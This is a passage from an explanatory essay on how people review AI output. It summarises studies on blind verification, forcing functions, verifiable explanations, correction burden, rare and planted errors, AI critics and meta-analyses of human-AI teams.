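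| All mistakes involve the most confusing 4% of candidates, and each examiner gets half of these wrong | 1% |
| As above, but the second examiner knows the first one's answer and repeats 90% of the mistakes | 1.8% |

If mistakes occur at random, the second check removes 98% of them. If both examiners struggle with the same lookalikes, it removes 50%. If the second examiner also knows what the first decided, it removes only 10%, although the paperwork looks the same in all three cases.

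Two people who see the same ranked list are not fully independent, even if they never speak to each other. The ranking may draw both towards the same candidate, and neither can find a person the search left out. Shuffling the list for one of them would remove the shared ranking, but both would still see the most confusing lookalike.

Mayfield's verifier received only the latent print and Mayfield's prints, not the list, and he knew that a colleague had already declared a match. The court's expert didn't work for the FBI, but he also knew its answer. Article 14 requires two people to verify a match "separately", which doesn't clearly rule out telling one of them what the other decided.

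Experiments support the concern that knowing the answer can bias a verifier. *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage* (Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim, 2009) found that irrelevant information about a case biased laypeople who were verifying fingerprint comparisons. Dror and Wertheim quote the paper as reporting strong evidence that such information can also bias some specialists.

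The FBI has since required its examiners to finish and document their analysis of a latent print before they see any candidate, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011). This would have preserved a record of the features that the Mayfield examiner later reinterpreted. The laboratory has also introduced blind verification, in which the second examiner doesn't know the first one's conclusion. In the table, this moves the error rate from the third row to the second.

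Moving from the second row to the first requires evidence that doesn't depend on the resemblance. If the software has found an innocent person whose print or face is very similar, a third or fourth examiner may be fooled too. Daoud's fingerprints settled the Mayfield case, and in Detroit, asking where Williams had been that evening could have helped more than looking at the photos again.

Records of disagreement can show whether a second check is effective. The unit chief in the Mayfield case told the Inspector General that he had never had to resolve a dispute between an examiner and a verifier since taking the post in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. This may mean that the first examiners were almost always right, or that the verifiers were almost always willing to agree. An office can find out which by giving its verifiers some similar pairs that it knows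 do not match.

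## Which review designs reduce missed errors

A reviewer working alone can adapt blind verification to an AI by forming her own judgement before she sees its answer. Researchers have tested this and several other review designs. Most of the designs that reduce missed errors either take more time or lead reviewers to reject more correct output.

### Judging first and forced pauses

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. Their 199 online participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photos of meals, then chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement that would taste similar. A simulated AI suggested answers, but on a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate.

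Some participants worked without AI, and some saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. The rest had to give their own answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear. Psychologists call such requirements cognitive forcing functions. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Suggestion after an obstacle |
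|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people who faced an obstacle before seeing its suggestion gave more than three times as many correct answers as those who saw it immediately. But people without AI did much better still, so the obstacles prevented less than half of the loss in accuracy from wrong suggestions.

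The obstacles didn't improve overall accuracy, which suggests that they also made people reject some good advice. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people were correct about 72% of the time with an immediate suggestion and 67% after an obstacle. This gap could easily be due to chance. If it is real, the obstacles raise overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. With a more reliable AI, they would make sense only where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

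The three obstacles didn't differ significantly in their effect, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than a short wait. However, the wait adds only 30 seconds to each question, while judging first takes as long as doing the task from scratch, plus the time to compare the two answers. A radiologist who reads a mammogram in half a minute could have time for that, but a committee secretary would no longer need the draft after writing her own minutes.

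A reviewer could still make just the most important decision before seeing the AI's output. For example, a doctor might read a patient's message and note the most dangerous possible cause before opening the drafted reply. This would take a few seconds and might have helped the doctors who missed the child's ketoacidosis, though the meal experiment is only indirect evidence for this approach.

Users' opinions are a poor guide to which design is safest. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study found the system more complex when it put an obstacle in their way. Those who trusted the AI more, or said they would like to use the system often, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

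### Explanations that make checking easier

Developers often add explanations to help people decide when to trust an AI. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. On this view, an explanation reduces missed errors only if it makes checking much easier.

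One experiment used mazes with four possible exits. An AI picked an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half of the 340 participants saw only the AI's answer, while the others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

People who saw the highlighted route accepted fewer wrong answers in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but it made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Solving a large maze takes much more effort than checking whether a coloured line crosses a wall. In a small maze, finding the exit is almost as easy as checking the line.

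In a second experiment, the explanation gave the route in words, such as "left, up, right". The words contained the same information as the highlighted line, but people had to trace each step themselves, and they accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw no explanation.

The researchers then made the mistakes obvious by changing the line's colour after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. This version has limited practical use, because software that can tell when its route crosses a wall could reject the route itself. But the result shows that people rarely accept an answer they can see is wrong. A separate program can sometimes help in the same way by checking the output against fixed rules, as automated tests do for code.

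*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) applies a similar argument to the wider research on explanations. Many AI systems explain an answer by showing which information influenced it most. For example, a program that calls a hotel review fake might highlight the words "amazing" and "husband". The reader learns what the program relied on, but still can't tell whether the review is fake. But if a program answers a factual question and highlights the sentence containing the answer in a trusted source, the reader can check the answer.

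Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies and sort them by whether the AI's explanation let people verify its answer. They also note whether the person and AI together did better than either alone.

| Explanation | Results | Did the person and AI together beat both alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Let people verify the answer | 5 | Yes, in all 5 |
| Did not let people verify the answer | 24 | No in 21; yes in 3, but people did as well without the explanation |

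The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when they already knew the results. They also acknowledge that explanations allow verification to varying degrees. For example, a reviewer who sees a highlighted route pass through a wall can tell that the route is invalid, but not that the exit is wrong, since another route might lead there.

A link beside each statement to the relevant part of the recording would help the committee secretary. In Lijo's model of checking, the secretary takes an average of 6.2 minutes to find an error. If the links cut this to two minutes, her best checking time would fall from nearly 21 minutes to about nine, and the share of meeting minutes she sends out with an error would fall from 1.1% to 0.3%. But the links wouldn't help her notice that the postponed audit is missing from the meeting minutes.

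### Requiring people to correct what they flag

Reviewers may also flag fewer errors when each flag creates more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, the experiment on greenhouse gas figures, half of the participants only had to flag values they thought were wrong. The other half also had to type the correct value, and they flagged fewer errors.

Everyone saw the same ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong value. People who had to type corrections accepted more of the wrong values than those who didn't, but they also rejected fewer of the right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but there was no difference once the researchers adjusted for people's characteristics and the time they spent.

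The paper's abstract stresses the wrong values people accepted and leaves out the needless corrections they avoided. Together, the results suggest that the extra work made people more reluctant to flag anything, but no worse at telling correct values from wrong ones. That reluctance helps if needless corrections are the main problem, but it does harm if a missed error means hours of lost time and a false alarm only a minute, as in most high-stakes work.

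The researchers suggest having one group judge the values and another correct those it flags. The first group would have no reason to avoid flagging, but the second would have to read each flagged table again. Participants spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the last seven tables, so rereading could add most of a minute per flagged value. A faster option is to have one person mark all the errors first and repair them later, as SynAnno does for synapses. The reviewer would still know that each mark meant more work, but could judge a whole batch without interruption.

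Effort doesn't explain all the errors people missed. Participants caught 82% of values with a typo, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of values that broke a reporting rule, even though the rules were printed on every screen. Promising a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. People who don't understand a rule need training or a more qualified colleague, and an easier way to flag errors won't help them much.

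### Repairing, regenerating and instructing

A reviewer who finds an error can fix it by hand, ask the AI for a new version, or tell it what to change. Making these repairs easier could mean fewer errors get through, because reviewers would have less reason to ignore the ones they find. Two small studies from 2026 compare these options, but neither measured how many errors people missed.

In *Toward Low-Burden Image-Based Dietary Assessment Through Human-AI Collaborative Correction*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied food records that software had generated from meal photos. Thirty participants corrected five records by hand in MyFitnessPal, a commercial food diary, and five by instructing an AI. The researchers gave them a card that named the food and described its preparation, so they mainly had to fix known errors, although they judged the portion size themselves.

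| | Editing by hand | Instructing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for five records | 318 seconds | 251 seconds |
| Average clicks for five records | 44 | 21 |
| Typical workload rating, out of 100 | 55 | 36 |
| Average error in calories | 103 | 72 |

Instructing the AI halved the number of clicks but cut the time per record by only a fifth, about 13 seconds, probably because people still had to phrase the request, wait for the result and check it. All but three participants preferred this method.

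Everyone edited by hand first, so practice may have made the second method look faster. The two methods also used different apps and food databases, which could explain some of the difference in time and calories. Accuracy for protein, carbohydrate and fat was about the same with both.

An instruction can also change more than the reviewer intended. If she tells the AI that the milk was almond milk, it has to update the calories and other nutrients, and it may also change the portion. If she checks only the milk, she could miss an error that the correction introduced. Liu and colleagues' system lets her compare the new record with the old one before accepting it.

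*OmniScribble* (Trinh, To and Le, 2026) looked at how people choose between repairing an AI's output and regenerating it. Eight people used an AI to animate sketches. The AI first proposed which lines belonged to each object, then how the object should move. At each stage, people could accept the proposal, edit it by hand or ask for a new one.

They accepted 27 of the 32 proposals immediately, repaired two by hand, and asked the AI to redo the other three. After one new attempt, one of those three needed another attempt and two needed repairs by hand.

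People said they preferred to fix small, local faults by hand, partly because a new version might spoil something already right. They asked for a new version when the fault affected the whole movement and was easy to describe, such as an object going the wrong way. A motion path typically took 37 seconds if they accepted it, 93 seconds if they corrected it, and 158 seconds if they drew it themselves. Correction therefore seems faster than starting over, but the 93-second figure comes from only four paths. The task also had no right answer beyond what each person wanted, so accepting a flawed proposal wasn't necessarily a mistake.

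A simple calculation shows when to ask for a new version. If each attempt has the same chance of success, the average time is:

time to regenerate = (time to instruct and wait + time to recheck) ÷ chance of success

Suppose the secretary can repair a muddled section of the minutes by hand in 15 minutes. Asking for a new draft takes two minutes, rechecking it takes ten, and three new drafts in four are good enough. Getting a good enough draft then takes 16 minutes on average, slightly longer than repair. If her software highlights every change and she needs only two minutes to check them, the average falls to just over five minutes. The highlights should come from an automatic comparison of the two versions, because the AI's own description of its changes may be incomplete.

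### Rare errors and planted errors

As machines improve, reviewers may find it harder to notice the errors that remain. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues showed this effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), in which volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures of everyday objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

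People miss targets partly because they learn how long a search is usually worth. If they keep finding nothing, they give up sooner, often before they would have reached the target. They may also become less willing to report something doubtful when they expect it to be nothing.

Better machines can still leave fewer errors overall, even when reviewers miss a larger share of them. At Wolfe's rates, volunteers would miss 3.5 tools per hundred pictures when half the pictures contain one, and 0.3 when one in a hundred does, so a fiftyfold drop in tools cuts misses only about twelvefold. A manager who assumed that reviewers would still catch 93% of errors would expect about 0.07 misses per hundred pictures, less than a quarter of the 0.3 calculated from Wolfe's rates. Volunteers searching pictures may behave differently from professionals reading text, so these numbers are only an illustration.

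Airport security uses a method called threat image projection to keep screeners alert. Software adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. Screeners who report the image get a message that it was artificial. The system also records the images they miss. Screeners therefore see threats more often, and their employer learns how many they catch.

An office could plant errors in machine drafts in the same way and, before the drafts go out, remove any that the reviewer misses. This would measure the share of errors she finds, which is needed for the break-even calculation, but a precise estimate takes many planted errors. If the secretary found 40 out of 50, her true rate could be from about 69% to 91%. With her other figures unchanged, the break-even time lost per escaped error would be between about 3.5 and 15.5 hours.

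The planted errors also need to resemble real ones. If they are easier to spot, the office will overestimate how well its reviewers catch real errors, and the reviewers may learn to look only for the artificial kind. Some should be omissions, which an office can create by deleting a correct item such as the postponed audit. Planted errors take up reviewers' time, and any left in by mistake could end up in the finished work.

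A few errors at the start of a session may not make people more careful. In *Bias in the Loop*, the first three values were all wrong for half of the participants and all right for the others, and this had no clear effect on how well they judged the next seven. But four of those seven were wrong for everyone, so neither group had long to get used to correct values. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether planting errors among hundreds of good drafts would help.

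### AI critics

A second AI can also make errors easier to find. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained language models at OpenAI to write comments on problems in AI-written code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the models' comments to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. The models also found more bugs than paid human reviewers did. In ChatGPT training data, they found hundreds of errors in answers rated "flawless".

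The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a reviewer to break working code. People working with a critic found about as many bugs as the critic did alone but reported fewer false ones, so people seem to have helped mainly by rejecting false alarms, not by finding bugs the critic had missed.

False alarms use up some of the time that critics save. Suppose a report contains 1,000 statements, ten of them wrong, and a critic flags eight of the errors along with 40 correct statements. If each flag takes two minutes to check, the reviewer finds the eight errors in 96 minutes. Checking every statement for a minute each would take nearly 17 hours. The reviewer can stop at the flags if the two remaining errors are minor. If either could be disastrous, the reviewer still has to search the unmarked statements, which is hard to do well, as the radiologists who missed unmarked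 cancers show.

The 2024 critics are several generations old, and newer models are much better at finding bugs. More recent studies show how people use critics, but give less evidence about how many errors people still miss. Liu and colleagues' food diary has four AI critics that look for likely mistakes, such as a missing ingredient or unnoticed cooking oil, and suggest corrections. The user chooses which to apply. Of the 30 participants, 22 rated the suggestions as helpful. But the participants already knew what was in the meals, so they could dismiss a false suggestion more easily than most reviewers could.

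In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used an AI to check other AIs' work on a review of scientific studies. Agents built on OpenAI's models selected the studies and extracted the numbers, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rechecked samples of 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions based on a paper's abstract and 83% of those based on full text. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the results it rechecked.

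This is encouraging, but 30 papers are too few to rule out occasional errors. The researchers also point out that the two companies' models might make the same mistakes. If so, a second model would confirm an error, much as the second fingerprint examiner did in the Mayfield case.

Critics may also help more with minor errors than with serious ones, as in the code review study that Kamalı and colleagues cite. Counting the errors a critic finds can therefore exaggerate how much safer the critic makes the finished work. A test with planted serious errors would be better, especially if it compared reviewers' results with and without the critic.

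### Deciding and creating

Individual experiments show what can work, but not how well people and AI usually do together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together.

Each result is a standardised difference called Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. This makes it possible to combine results from different tasks. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. A positive number below means that the combination did better.

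| Comparison | Difference (g) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Combination and people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 to +0.74 |
| Combination and the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| The same, where people did better than the AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| The same, where the AI did better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

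People did better with AI than without it, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. This standard is demanding and slightly unfair, because picking the better one after seeing the scores favours whichever was lucky. To use the better one alone, an organisation also has to know in advance which it is, and the law may require a person to decide anyway.

In the decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, as a radiologist does when deciding whether to recall a woman. In the creation tasks, they produced open-ended work such as text or images. Combinations did significantly better at creating than at deciding, but only 34 of the 370 results came from creation tasks, and the average gain in those tasks could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creating something often combines work that needs human insight with routine work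 that AI can do, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision.

Two experiments from the same research project show why it matters whether the person or the AI is better at the task. People alone identified fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. The researchers think that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. A reviewer who is much worse than the AI may therefore introduce more errors than she removes, unless she has information the AI lacks.

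These experiments took place before most people used generative AI at work. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers, nearly all of them new since the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The 0.35 figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without the most unusual ones. AI agents did nearly all of the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

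The earlier analysis found no significant effect from explanations or confidence scores, but in the later one, AI improved people's performance more when it explained its answers. Neither analysis separated explanations that let people verify an answer from those that only described the AI's reasoning, the distinction Fok and Weld consider decisive.

Dividing the work between people and AI looks more promising than having a person review every answer, but the evidence is limited. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis gave people and AI separate parts of a task, and their average gain of 0.22 could be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, but the researchers tested many such patterns without correcting for the number of tests. The MASAI trial used a related approach, assigning a second reader only to the mammograms with the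 highest risk scores.
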